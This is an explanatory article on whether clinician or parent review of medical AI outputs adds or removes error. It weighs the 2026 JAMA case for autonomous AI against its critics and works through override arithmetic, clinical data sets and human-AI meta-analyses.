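# Whether taking clinicians and parents out of algorithm-guided health decisions reduces harm

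## The question, and the argument for taking people out

Algorithms in health care now read scans, suggest diagnoses, sort patients by urgency, set drug doses and renew prescriptions. Some are narrow programs that do one job, and others are large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, which take questions and give answers in ordinary prose. In most of these uses, a person stands between the algorithm's output and what happens to the patient: a clinician approves the answer, a patient decides whether to follow it, or a parent measures out the medicine. Medical associations regard that person as a safeguard, but some authors now argue that people in this position add more error than they remove. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), an interview with one of those authors, cites a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA) in which 81% of doctors said they used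 AI in their work.

In WBUR's radio programme *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025), Raja-Elie Abdulnour, a critical care physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, described treating a patient who was on a ventilator with pneumonia and had tested positive for streptococcus. The obvious step was to switch from broad antibiotics to a narrow one aimed at that bacterium. But Abdulnour remembered that the same patient had had the same symptoms and test result a few months earlier, and that treatment for streptococcus had not worked. He wondered whether the new result was a trace of the old infection, so he asked OpenEvidence, a program that searches the medical literature. Its answer, which included references, was that the test could be a false positive. He read the full answer, looked up the references and kept the patient on broad antibiotics. The patient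 improved and came off the ventilator, and later tests supported the program's answer.

Abdulnour accepted the program's advice, which was right whether or not he read it, so the case cannot show whether his check was useful. His clear contribution was asking the question. If the program had endorsed the positive test and he had overruled it, his decision would have been an override, which is any decision to depart from an algorithm's recommendation, whether the person turns out right or wrong. If the program had been wrong, his override would have spared a very sick patient the wrong drug. If the program had been right, he would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the patient would have borne the consequences. Both kinds of override happen. The question is whether patients come to less harm when clinicians, patients or parents are taken out of algorithm-guided decisions.

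### What the person in the middle does

Such a person is an intermediary, who can have three separate roles. The input role is to observe the patient and supply the algorithm with information. The checking role is to accept, change or reject what the algorithm returns. The execution role is to carry out the decision, for instance by measuring and giving a dose. Abdulnour did input work when he connected the test with the earlier infection and put the question to the program, and checking work when he read the references. His team carried out the decision.

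His memory was private information, meaning something relevant that a person knows and the algorithm has not received. Chida (2026) gives a more everyday example in *The Most Important Thing AI Can’t Do in Medicine*. As a medical student in Miami, she saw a woman with abdominal pain and constipation and concluded that it was irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervising physician asked the woman the same questions, then noticed that she was looking at the floor and asked what was worrying her. The woman said that her sister had just learned she had stage 4 colon cancer. Irritable bowel syndrome remained the leading diagnosis, but the rest of the visit dealt with the patient's fears and her future cancer screening. An algorithm working from the student's summary would have named the same condition without any information about the sister.

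A hospital could stop requiring a doctor to approve each output and still depend on one nurse to describe the patient and another to give the drug. People who write about "removing the human" usually mean the person who checks the output, and it is easy to overlook the people in the other roles. A reader's comment beneath a blog post by the oncologist Vinay Prasad claims that in every study where a model beats physicians, a human expert had first assembled the case and made sure that it was complete and true, so the AI had human help. This isn't true of every study, because in at least one the AI collected the facts from patients itself, but it is true of studies that use prepared cases.

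People can also be involved in checking to different degrees. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. In other systems, nobody watches the individual case. A system is autonomous if its output takes effect without a person approving that case, whether or not anyone is monitoring. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel used nearly the same definition in a 2026 proposal to license such systems. *Six Reasons We Are Not Ready for Autonomous AI Doctors*, an essay against the proposal, quotes their definition, which is based on the absence of "clinician review of each case". Even when a person's approval is required, that person may not always review the output. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* describes traditional decision-support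 tools as ones whose outputs a human checks "at least in theory".

### Three comparisons and two kinds of result

Researchers can score three conditions: the person alone, the person with AI, and AI alone, where nobody alters the algorithm's answer. What a study can show depends on which two it compares. Suppose that doctors diagnose 60% of cases correctly unaided and 70% with a tool, and that the tool alone would diagnose 80% correctly. A hospital that compared doctors with and without the tool would rightly conclude that the tool helped, but it would not learn that the tool alone would have been ten points more accurate than the doctors using it. To learn whether the person helps, researchers have to compare the person with AI against AI alone.

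Adam Rodman directs AI programs at a Harvard-affiliated research centre and has run two randomised trials of this kind. According to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, he told a symposium in 2025 that giving people an AI system does not by itself improve their performance, and that any improvement falls short of what the system would achieve alone.

What the researchers score also matters. A process measure records what somebody did, such as making a correct diagnosis, choosing a suitable test or writing a complete note. An outcome measure records what then happened to the patient, such as death, a complication or a failed treatment. Diagnostic accuracy is a process measure, and it is quick to collect because a panel of experts can mark answers to a vignette, a written case that stands in for a real patient, in an afternoon. Measuring outcomes takes many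 real patients and more time. Patients can still have poor outcomes when the process measure looks excellent. Peter Brodeur, a co-first author of a 2026 study in *Science* in which an OpenAI model outperformed physicians at clinical reasoning, says in TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* that a model may put the right diagnosis at the top of its list and also propose needless tests that expose the patient to harm.

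Psychologists and medical researchers have named three mechanisms that might lead a competent person with a good adviser to do worse than the adviser. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when one knows it is more accurate than one's own judgement. An averse doctor overrides the algorithm too often. If the algorithm is mostly right, most of those overrides will reject correct advice unless the doctor can tell when the advice is wrong.

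Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Nicholson Price's view that this bias will continue to cloud clinicians' judgement in high-pressure situations, and that rushed workloads, worst in poorly funded settings, leave little room for careful oversight. A doctor who accepted all of an AI's advice would score exactly the same as the AI alone. Automation bias therefore cannot explain why a doctor and an algorithm together do worse than the algorithm, though it can explain why a doctor assigned to check the algorithm catches none of its errors.

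Deskilling, the loss of a person's own skill after a period of relying on automation, happens more slowly. It would leave the checker less able to recognise errors.

### The argument in JAMA

In August 2026 *JAMA* published a short opinion essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and oncologist at the University of Pennsylvania and former White House health adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; Neal Khosla, who runs the online clinic Curai Health; and his father Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist. They argue against the common view that the best care will come from physicians aided by AI.

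They reviewed the articles on AI in medicine published since January 2024 and concluded that LLMs rival or outperform physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering relevant information, forming a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the findings), choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the studies behind this conclusion. Physicians who judged transcripts of 159 simulated consultations rated Google's experimental system AMIE favourably 97% of the time for eliciting the patient's complaint, against 50% for human doctors, and 88% against 35% for reviewing symptoms across the body. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internists did so in 15.9% of a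 subset of 302. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system working to a fixed budget was right about four times as often as physicians, who could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, and its tests cost 19.1% less per case. For chronic disease, the essay relies partly on a trial in which a voice assistant adjusted patients' insulin.

The authors' argument depends mostly on the next step, which is that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone at a task, it is also better than humans and AI together. They base this on two pooled analyses, one of 106 experiments in many fields and one of 52 clinical studies, and also cite the history of chess. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. For some years afterwards a strong player with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but by 2017 programs had overtaken even the best human-computer teams. epocrates' *Will AI alone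 best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) highlights a medical example in which GPT-4 alone reached a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92% and physicians who used it reached 76%.

Emanuel explained the logic to Southwick using a rough figure of 99.9% for the AI's accuracy. If AI is right that often, doctors who correct it will have very few errors to fix and many right answers they could change by mistake, so the better the AI gets, the more likely it is that a given correction is wrong. The essay applies this reasoning to supervision generally and predicts that people in the loop, or on it, will worsen the AI's performance when their job is to correct its errors.

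The authors then argue that time favors AI. Models keep improving, while physicians are prone to algorithm aversion and exposed to deskilling. The essay reports algorithm aversion in about 75% of studies on the subject, most strongly among highly trained experts, and for deskilling it cites endoscopists who had worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy. The authors forecast that autonomous AI that surpasses AI-aided physicians will probably be ready for real use in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, and they say regulators, insurers and medical schools should prepare for it now. The essay concludes that AI alone "may" provide better care at the five tasks, which the authors call unsettling but probable. That claim is softer than the headlines it produced. Emanuel and Baker-Butler returned to the subject in STAT on 9 September with *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some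 medical tasks by 2030* (2026), whose title again limits the claim to "some" tasks.

The essay includes many caveats. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases rather than clinics, which the authors attribute partly to liability, regulatory and payment rules that make live tests of unsupervised AI difficult. A few recent studies still found that physicians matched or outperformed AI, for example at diagnosing an intermittent form of atrial fibrillation and cases with atypical features. LLMs remain unpredictable when researchers deliberately try to make them fail. Surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy require human hands. According to epocrates, radiology is a clear exception because AI alone has not reliably outperformed radiologists, and radiologists working with AI still do best.

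The authors are less generous to some contrary evidence. They discount a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But epocrates notes that newer models have also replaced those in the studies the essay relies on. In the interview with Southwick, Emanuel added that nobody knows how often doctors misdiagnose, which leaves the human side of the comparison uncertain. He also said that hospitals will need doctors who can work unaided when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down.

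The authors also have financial interests in the question. Neal Khosla's company, Curai, would gain directly from rules that allowed care without a physician, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's openly hostile *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* points out that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with a health-care portfolio. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Emanuel had for years dismissed Vinod Khosla's prediction that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035. He changed his mind after reading a book by Wachter, then brought Khosla in to test the premise, and Khosla proposed adding his son. The same article describes Curai as treating patients with AI but keeping a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. Prasad, who finds the central claim entirely possible, thinks the complaint about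 interests proves little, because most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend.

### The replies

The AMA has long called AI "augmented intelligence", to stress that it should assist. In the same week as the essay, it released a framework on the physician's role, written with the Digital Medicine Society. The two organisations concede that individual tasks will change but hold that physicians remain responsible for weighing evidence, handling uncertainty and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop." He doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The Medical Republic quotes his LinkedIn comment that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, "but medicine is not a collection of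 tasks". According to TecnoAndroid, he also objects that many of the studies were simulations without blinding and that some do not support the thesis.

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internists, takes a similar view. Its position statement, as quoted by Medical Economics, says that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' reasoning and decisions. Both associations base their case on responsibility and on what medicine consists of, not on a claim that a clinician and an algorithm together are more accurate than the algorithm alone. A study of diagnostic accuracy could therefore fully support the essay without answering their argument.

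Wachter is harder to classify. He chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and in his book *A Giant Leap* he expects the highest tier of care to come from physicians with AI, with AI-only care as medicine's "economy class". Yet he co-wrote the proposal to license autonomous systems. He also accepts the essay's main premise for cases where the facts have been curated, agreeing that AI will often outperform doctors there and that doctors may get in the way when they intervene. His first objection is that real patients do not arrive with curated facts and usually cannot tell which details matter. He calls his second objection the doorman fallacy, which is to define a job by its most visible task and so misjudge what is lost when a machine takes over that task. People once expected automatic doors to replace doormen, but doormen also take in parcels, feed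 pets and listen to complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them.

Wachter printed Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply in full in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). On the objection about curated facts, they cite AMIE's scores for history-taking and a study of 461 real visits in which the AI questioned the patients itself. They reject an Oxford experiment that Wachter had relied on, because its participants relayed someone else's symptoms to a chatbot. They write that it proves only that laypeople should not stand between patients and AI for diagnosis. They do not discuss parents, who must speak for a small child. On the comparison with a doorman, they reply that keeping a doorman kills nobody, whereas doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. Wachter's introduction to the reply narrows the disagreement considerably. He now agrees that AI will eventually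 learn to make sense of messy, real cases. He still thinks they give too little attention to what physicians bring beyond diagnosis and choice of treatment, and to the likelihood that patients will go on valuing it.

In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he also asks, crediting the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello, whether it is fair to make a physician the safeguard against a system that was right the last 20 times, and then to let the patient sue the physician when it goes wrong. He wants to keep human supervision, but this is an argument against supervision that is only nominal.

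Sumant Ranji objects to what the studies measure. He writes that health-care quality research has traditionally followed Avedis Donabedian's triad of structures (what a clinic has), processes (what it does) and outcomes. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, he recalls that hospitals spent decades improving measurable processes and found that some were strongly linked to patients' health while others had hardly any link. Most of the studies that support the essay measure processes, often with simulated patients. Ranji cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved the records of diagnosis and treatment but did not reduce treatment failure. He wants comparisons in real care that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience before anyone replaces clinicians or clinician-AI teams. The cardiologist Eric Topol raised a similar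 objection on X, writing that the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine.

### Dividing the work

A third position, between having physicians supervise everything AI does and removing them, is to divide the work between AI and physicians so that they don't make decisions jointly. Its supporters divide the work differently. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, considers AI's main achievement so far to be interpreting medical images, where randomised trials support its use. Topol expects AI next to take over clerical data work and give patients more autonomy, so that physicians can attend to the person instead of the screen. A proposal in Axios' *Future of Health Care* assigns routine tasks to AI and complex decisions to physicians.

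Rodman told the Penn symposium that having a person approve every output leads to deskilling, wastes time and does not scale, but that systems with no human involvement are clearly not the answer either. He argued that AI should do what it excels at while people monitor it without approving each output. He thinks a hospital has to deploy a system with a human in the loop first and then loosen the supervision step by step. In his view, liability discourages hospitals from trying this because it currently falls on the individual clinician.

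All of these versions keep much of the JAMA essay's reasoning about double-checking, at least for the cases given to AI. They differ from it on how large AI's share should be and whether monitoring is worthwhile. Unlike the all-or-nothing positions, they also require a reliable way to tell in advance which cases should go to AI and which to people. A routine headache and an early brain haemorrhage, for example, may look alike when cases are being sorted.

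### What the evidence has to decide

Several of the claims in this dispute are empirical, and each calls for a different sort of study.

- AI outperforms physicians with the information that real patients and real records supply, and not only on prepared cases. Vignettes cannot settle this.
- When AI is the more accurate party, people who review its answers spoil more right ones than they repair wrong ones. This needs all three conditions in one experiment, or records of overrides together with some independent way of knowing who was right.
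- Aversion and deskilling are large enough in daily practice to matter, and training or better design will not cure them.
- Gains in accuracy reach the patient as less harm. Only outcome measures bear on this.
- After the checker leaves, somebody or something still fills the input and execution roles well enough. Here the answer could differ between an intensive care unit and a family kitchen.

The forecast for 2030 is also empirical, but it concerns models that do not exist yet, so current studies can at most show a trend.

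No trial will settle other parts of the dispute, such as how much accuracy a patient should give up for a conversation like the one in Miami, or who should be held responsible for an error that no person approved. Emanuel himself expects the public to forgive a death caused by human error more readily than one caused by a machine. Whether the law should reflect that attitude is a question of values, so two people could agree on every figure and still answer it differently.

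## When a human check removes more error than it adds

Three numbers determine whether a person who checks an algorithm improves on it. The algorithm's error rate, e, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, s, is the share of those wrong outputs that the person corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of right outputs that the person changes to wrong ones.

After the review, some of the algorithm's errors remain because the reviewer missed them. They make up e(1 − s) of all cases. The reviewer has also created new errors by rejecting right answers, and these make up (1 − e)f. The final error rate is therefore

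e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f

which is lower than e only if

e·s > (1 − e)·f

The left side is the errors the reviewer removes, and the right side is the errors the reviewer adds. An equivalent condition is s/f > (1 − e)/e. Emanuel's figure of 99.9% accuracy means 999 right answers for every wrong one, so the catch rate would have to be more than 999 times the false override rate. Even a doctor who caught every error would make the results worse by wrongly overriding more than about one right answer in a thousand.

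If a reviewer always agrees with the algorithm, s and f are both zero and the error rate stays at e. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another also leaves the error rate unchanged.

### One reviewer and two algorithms

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 1,000 cases from each of two algorithms, catching 40% of each algorithm's errors and wrongly overriding 5% of its correct answers.

The weak algorithm is wrong 20% of the time, so in 1,000 cases it produces 200 wrong answers and 800 right ones. The reviewer corrects 80 of the wrong answers but changes 40 of the right ones to wrong. Errors fall from 200 to 160, which lowers the error rate to 16%.

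The strong algorithm is wrong 4% of the time, so it gives 40 wrong answers in 1,000 cases. The reviewer corrects 16 of these but also changes 48 right answers to wrong ones. This raises the number of errors from 40 to 72, or 7.2% of cases.

The same reviewer reduces total errors when checking the weak algorithm but increases them when checking the strong one. The break-even point is an algorithm error rate of f/(s + f), about 11% here. Two thirds of the reviewer's overrides are right with the weak algorithm (80 of 120), compared with a quarter with the strong one (16 of 64), though each override may feel equally justified at the time.

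These sums count every error equally, although some errors harm patients more than others. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging human oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and they warn that oversight can itself introduce errors. The condition can include severity by multiplying the errors removed by the average harm of a caught error, and the errors added by the average harm of an added one. With the strong algorithm, the reviewer removes 16 errors and adds 48, so review still reduces harm if the caught errors would have done, on average, more than three times as much harm as the added ones. That could well be true if the reviewer catches missed brain haemorrhages and the added errors are unnecessary scans, but not if the reviewer mostly catches minor errors. The calculation should use the severity of the errors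 the reviewer actually catches, which may not include the worst error the algorithm could make.

### Rates from seven clinical data sets

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, prove a closely related result about when a final decision is more accurate than both the person's own judgement and the algorithm's. Suppose the algorithm is more accurate than the person, and the final decision always follows them when they agree. Then the final decision is more accurate than both if and only if the algorithm is wrong in more than half of the cases where the decision sides with the person against it.

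They applied this to seven data sets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an algorithm's answer and then made a final diagnosis. The table gives rates calculated from the counts in their paper.

| Task | Algorithm's error | Catch rate | False override rate | Break-even error | Error after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures on spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | 11% | 12% |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 27% | 42% | 5% | 12% | 20% |
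| Ulcerative colitis activity | 20% | 63% | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 19% | 39% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| Bleeding on colonoscopy video | 17% | 49% | 16% | 25% | 22% |
| Heart rhythms on ECG | 30% | 29% | 17% | 38% | 34% |

Human review lowered the error rate in three data sets and raised it in four, though the rise for small-bowel lesions was only half a percentage point. Review also raised the error rate for ECGs, even though that algorithm was the least accurate of the seven. The radiologists who read knee scans caught a larger share of the algorithm's errors than the endoscopists who assessed colorectal lesions, but they made the overall result worse because they also rejected one in five correct answers. A hospital that recorded only the errors its doctors caught would have wrongly concluded that the radiologists were the better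 safeguard.

In all four failures, the algorithm had been more accurate than the unaided clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong algorithm makes people less willing to correct it. Their counts only partly support this, because the knee radiologists still corrected the algorithm readily. Their review failed because they rejected too many of its right answers.

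The table is an illustration, not an estimate of what happens in hospitals. Five of the seven algorithms were simulated, so the researchers could choose how often those five were wrong, and the X-ray row is based on only 288 readings. All the figures are process measures.

### Private information

Any reviewer can catch more errors by overriding the algorithm more often, but will also change more right answers to wrong ones. To improve this tradeoff, the reviewer has to get better at telling which outputs are wrong, and the clearest way to do that is to have information the algorithm lacks.

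The standard example of a justified override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but somebody who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore it. The fracture justifies an override because it is easy to verify, nearly decisive, and too rare for the formula to include.

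Meehl did not mean that clinicians should override formulas freely, since formulas had usually matched or beaten clinicians in the comparisons he knew. A clinician who treats every odd feature of a case as a broken leg will have a high false override rate. Campagner and colleagues describe their own condition in these terms, requiring the person to find real broken legs more often than they invent exceptions.

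In a 1996 paper on objections to statistical prediction, Grove and Meehl considered clinicians who accept that formulas do better on average but claim to be exceptions. They imagined 20 studies with five clinicians each, in which only one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. They argued that no clinician is entitled to claim to be one of those few without a track record. They added that keeping a record is easy, because clinics already make these predictions every day and a clerk could tally the hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

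They also pointed out that a formula can take a skilled clinician's rating or a nurse's note as an input. This weakens the case for a veto based on private information. Abdulnour's memory of the earlier infection was such an input. A person's private knowledge is a reason to keep that person supplying inputs if he or she can pass it on, but a reason to keep that person checking the result only where the algorithm cannot receive or use the information, as with Meehl's formula, which has no variable for broken legs.

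Researchers can test whether experts have such knowledge. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) presents a statistical test of whether an expert's forecasts contain something that no algorithm could reproduce from the recorded data, and applies it to emergency physicians and a common risk score for acute gastrointestinal bleeding. An expert must pass the test to add value, but passing does not guarantee it. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), adding physicians' judgement to an algorithm for 724 patients reduced the average squared error of the predictions from 0.144 to 0.136, but the difference could be due to chance. The paper suggests that using the physicians' judgement only for selected patients might still help.

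### Errors that differ from the algorithm's

Even without information the algorithm lacks, a person can also help by making different mistakes from it. A reviewer who finds the same cases hard will tend to agree with the algorithm's wrong outputs, and so catch few of them. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) gives the example of two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. Combining their answers according to confidence can improve on either one alone if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, but probably cannot if they trained at the same institution and use the same rules of thumb, so that the correlation is 0.8.

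Overall accuracy therefore matters less than which kinds of case each party judges well. Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that a weighted combination of a person's and an algorithm's judgments cannot be more accurate than both if one is at least as accurate as the other on every kind of case. A doctor who is less accurate on average can still help if they are better at some identifiable kind of case. In a *Nature Medicine* experiment described in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, AI did better when signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when images had atypical features or unrelated artefacts. But such differences can't be assumed. On forecasting questions outside medicine, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models' errors did not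 relate to people's errors in the way needed for the two to complement each other, and that prompts designed to produce that relation had little effect.

A human check can also add error when the person and the algorithm use the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a physician who doesn't realise that the AI's recommendation already takes account of a key test result. The physician counts the result a second time and becomes too confident. In their model, this can make a physician with AI perform worse than the same physician without it, even though the AI's advice is informative.

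In the model, which arrangement does best as AI improves depends on how much the person's knowledge overlaps with the AI's. If the overlap is low, the person and AI together do best at first, and AI alone overtakes them later. If the overlap is high, the person alone does best at first and AI alone does best later, with no stage at which the combination is best. In both cases, AI alone eventually does best if the AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. This is close to the JAMA essay's conclusion, but the model assumes that people's use of AI does not improve, and training might change that.

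### Overriding fewer cases

If a reviewer overrides only when very sure, both s and f fall, by amounts that depend on how well the reviewer's confidence tracks the truth. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a method from signal detection, the study of how people distinguish signals from noise. It records how often people accept correct advice (1 − f) and incorrect advice (1 − s), then uses these rates to calculate how well they tell the two apart, separately from their general readiness to accept advice.

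The same method shows what happens if the invented reviewer becomes choosier but no better at recognising errors.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | Error with the weak algorithm (20% alone) | Error with the strong algorithm (4% alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 40% | 5% | 16.0% | 7.2% |
| Choosier | 20% | 1.3% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Very choosy | 10% | 0.4% | 18.3% | just under 4.0% |

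Overriding selectively avoids nearly all the harm that review does to the strong algorithm's results, but it barely improves on leaving that algorithm alone, and it loses much of the benefit of reviewing the weak one. A reviewer needs better judgment to improve the strong algorithm's results noticeably. One who caught 20% of its errors with a false override rate of 0.5% would bring its error rate down to 3.7%. The right amount of overriding also depends on how good the algorithm is, which a doctor using a newly updated system may not know.

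### Why a conflicting prediction is hard to use

*The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an algorithm can outperform physicians only by contradicting them some of the time, so its advice is most valuable when it looks mistaken to them. But physicians do not know how to use information that conflicts with what they already believe, even when it would lead them to the right answer.

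Suppose, again with invented figures, that a doctor is wrong 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, an algorithm is wrong 4% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 22% of cases, and the algorithm will be right in 86% of those. A doctor who knew this would defer to the algorithm in most disagreements. But each disagreement is about a particular patient the doctor has examined, and the doctor has reasons for the diagnosis that the algorithm's answer seems to ignore. Compromise is often impossible too. Grove and Meehl point out that an admissions committee that disagrees with a formula about an applicant cannot both admit and reject him.

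The counts behind the table of seven data sets show that groups of clinicians can differ widely in how often they switch to the algorithm's answer. In 284 readings of knee scans, the radiologist's first answer was wrong and the algorithm's was right, and the radiologist switched in only 46 of them. Endoscopists in the same position with colorectal lesions switched in 827 of 1,078 readings, but they also gave up a right answer for the algorithm's wrong one in 540 of 1,494.

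A common suggestion is that clinicians should commit to an answer before seeing the algorithm's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first were noticeably more likely to defer to it. Forming a view first should therefore protect the catch rate. But it may not reduce the false override rate and could even raise it, since the knee radiologists had all committed to an answer first and mostly stuck to it. Marwaha and colleagues suggest changing how algorithms are designed, changing how physicians are trained, and adding structured procedures for handling disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* proposes collecting the two judgements independently and combining them by rule, so that nobody has to decide in the moment whether to back down.

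### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that each case has a right answer and that any departure from it is an error, which is not true of many medical decisions. An algorithm may recommend the treatment with the best chance of survival to a patient who would rather live fewer months and spend them at home. If the doctor then chooses a gentler treatment, a researcher who scores decisions against a guideline will record a false override, even though the patient got what they wanted. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore propose, in *Learning from Disagreement*, to treat clinicians' overrides as signals of preference that an algorithm could learn from.

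An override may reflect the doctor's own caution or concern about what patients will think, rather than the patient's preference. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) reports a randomised online experiment in which people who generally prefer more medical care disagreed strongly with a radiologist who recommended less than the AI did. Radiologists who recommended more did not seem to lose patients' confidence in the same way. A doctor who wants to keep patients' trust therefore has a reason to override the AI only in favour of more care. To separate values from errors, researchers have to ask why the person departed from the output, because comparing final answers does not show the reason.

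The formula also covers only the checking role, and e is the algorithm's error rate with its current inputs. If the reviewer also examines the patient and enters the symptoms, removing that person may raise e. The strong algorithm has an error rate of 4% alone and 7.2% under review, so the reviewer's overrides do harm. But if nobody else takes over the examination, and the algorithm is wrong 10% of the time with what the patient types in, removing the reviewer raises the error rate from 7.2% to 10%. In that case, it would be more sensible to keep the reviewer for the examination but no longer allow overrides. A correct output also doesn't help if the person who carries it out gives the wrong dose.

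Finally, the three rates can change. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare faults. The catch rate may therefore fall just because the algorithm has improved and makes fewer errors. Amin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a more accurate version of an AI system could make the team perform worse because people relied on it too much. Deskilling would lower the catch rate further.

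The algorithm's own error rate can also rise, for example when the patients or the equipment change, which engineers call model drift. Suppose a reviewer has worked with the strong algorithm for years and now accepts nearly everything, with a catch rate of 2% and a false override rate of 0.1%. This reviewer makes almost no difference while the algorithm is wrong 4% of the time. If the algorithm's error rate rises to 20%, the original reviewer would have brought it down to 16%, but this one leaves it at 19.7%. Gaube and colleagues recommend that somebody also monitor the system's performance across many cases and have it retrained or redesigned when that performance declines.

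## Experiments comparing physicians, AI alone, and physicians with AI

Researchers began comparing clinicians with statistical formulas decades before chatbots could suggest diagnoses. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 of these comparisons from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly outperformed the clinicians in a third to nearly half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians clearly outperformed them in only 6% to 16%. The clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the argument that talking to the patient gives them an advantage.

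These results compare a clinician working alone with a formula working alone, so they show little about what happens when the clinician can change the formula's answer.

### What counts as a gain

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that scored the person alone, AI alone and the two together. It is the larger of the two pooled analyses that the JAMA essay draws on.

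They distinguish two kinds of gain. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the same kind of person without it. Synergy, which is harder to achieve, means that the pair does better than both the person alone and AI alone. The table gives their main results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A g of 0.5 is conventionally considered a medium-sized effect.

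| Comparison | Pooled effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for tasks of deciding between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
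| The same, for tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The JAMA essay relies on the fourth row. When AI alone outperformed people, adding a person lowered the score by a fair amount.

That row averages very different experiments, and about 98% of the variation in the synergy results came from real differences between them rather than sampling error. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks in which the AI was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with AI 90%. By the error formula, a reviewer in either task needed a catch rate more than 2.7 times their false override rate to improve on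 the AI. People managed this with birds but not with hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust themselves. If so, combining people with AI is likely to reduce accuracy where the AI is stronger, but the loss depends on how well people judge the AI's advice, and it might be possible to improve that judgment instead of removing people.

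The analysis was not limited to medicine. Doctors took part in some of the experiments, and crowdworkers or students in others. The type of participant made no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring, but the search ended before any of the chatbot trials described below came out. Choosing the better of human or AI after seeing their scores also makes the test for synergy slightly harsh, because a narrow lead is partly due to luck. The augmentation results, but not the synergy results, showed signs of publication bias, so the +0.64 may be too high.

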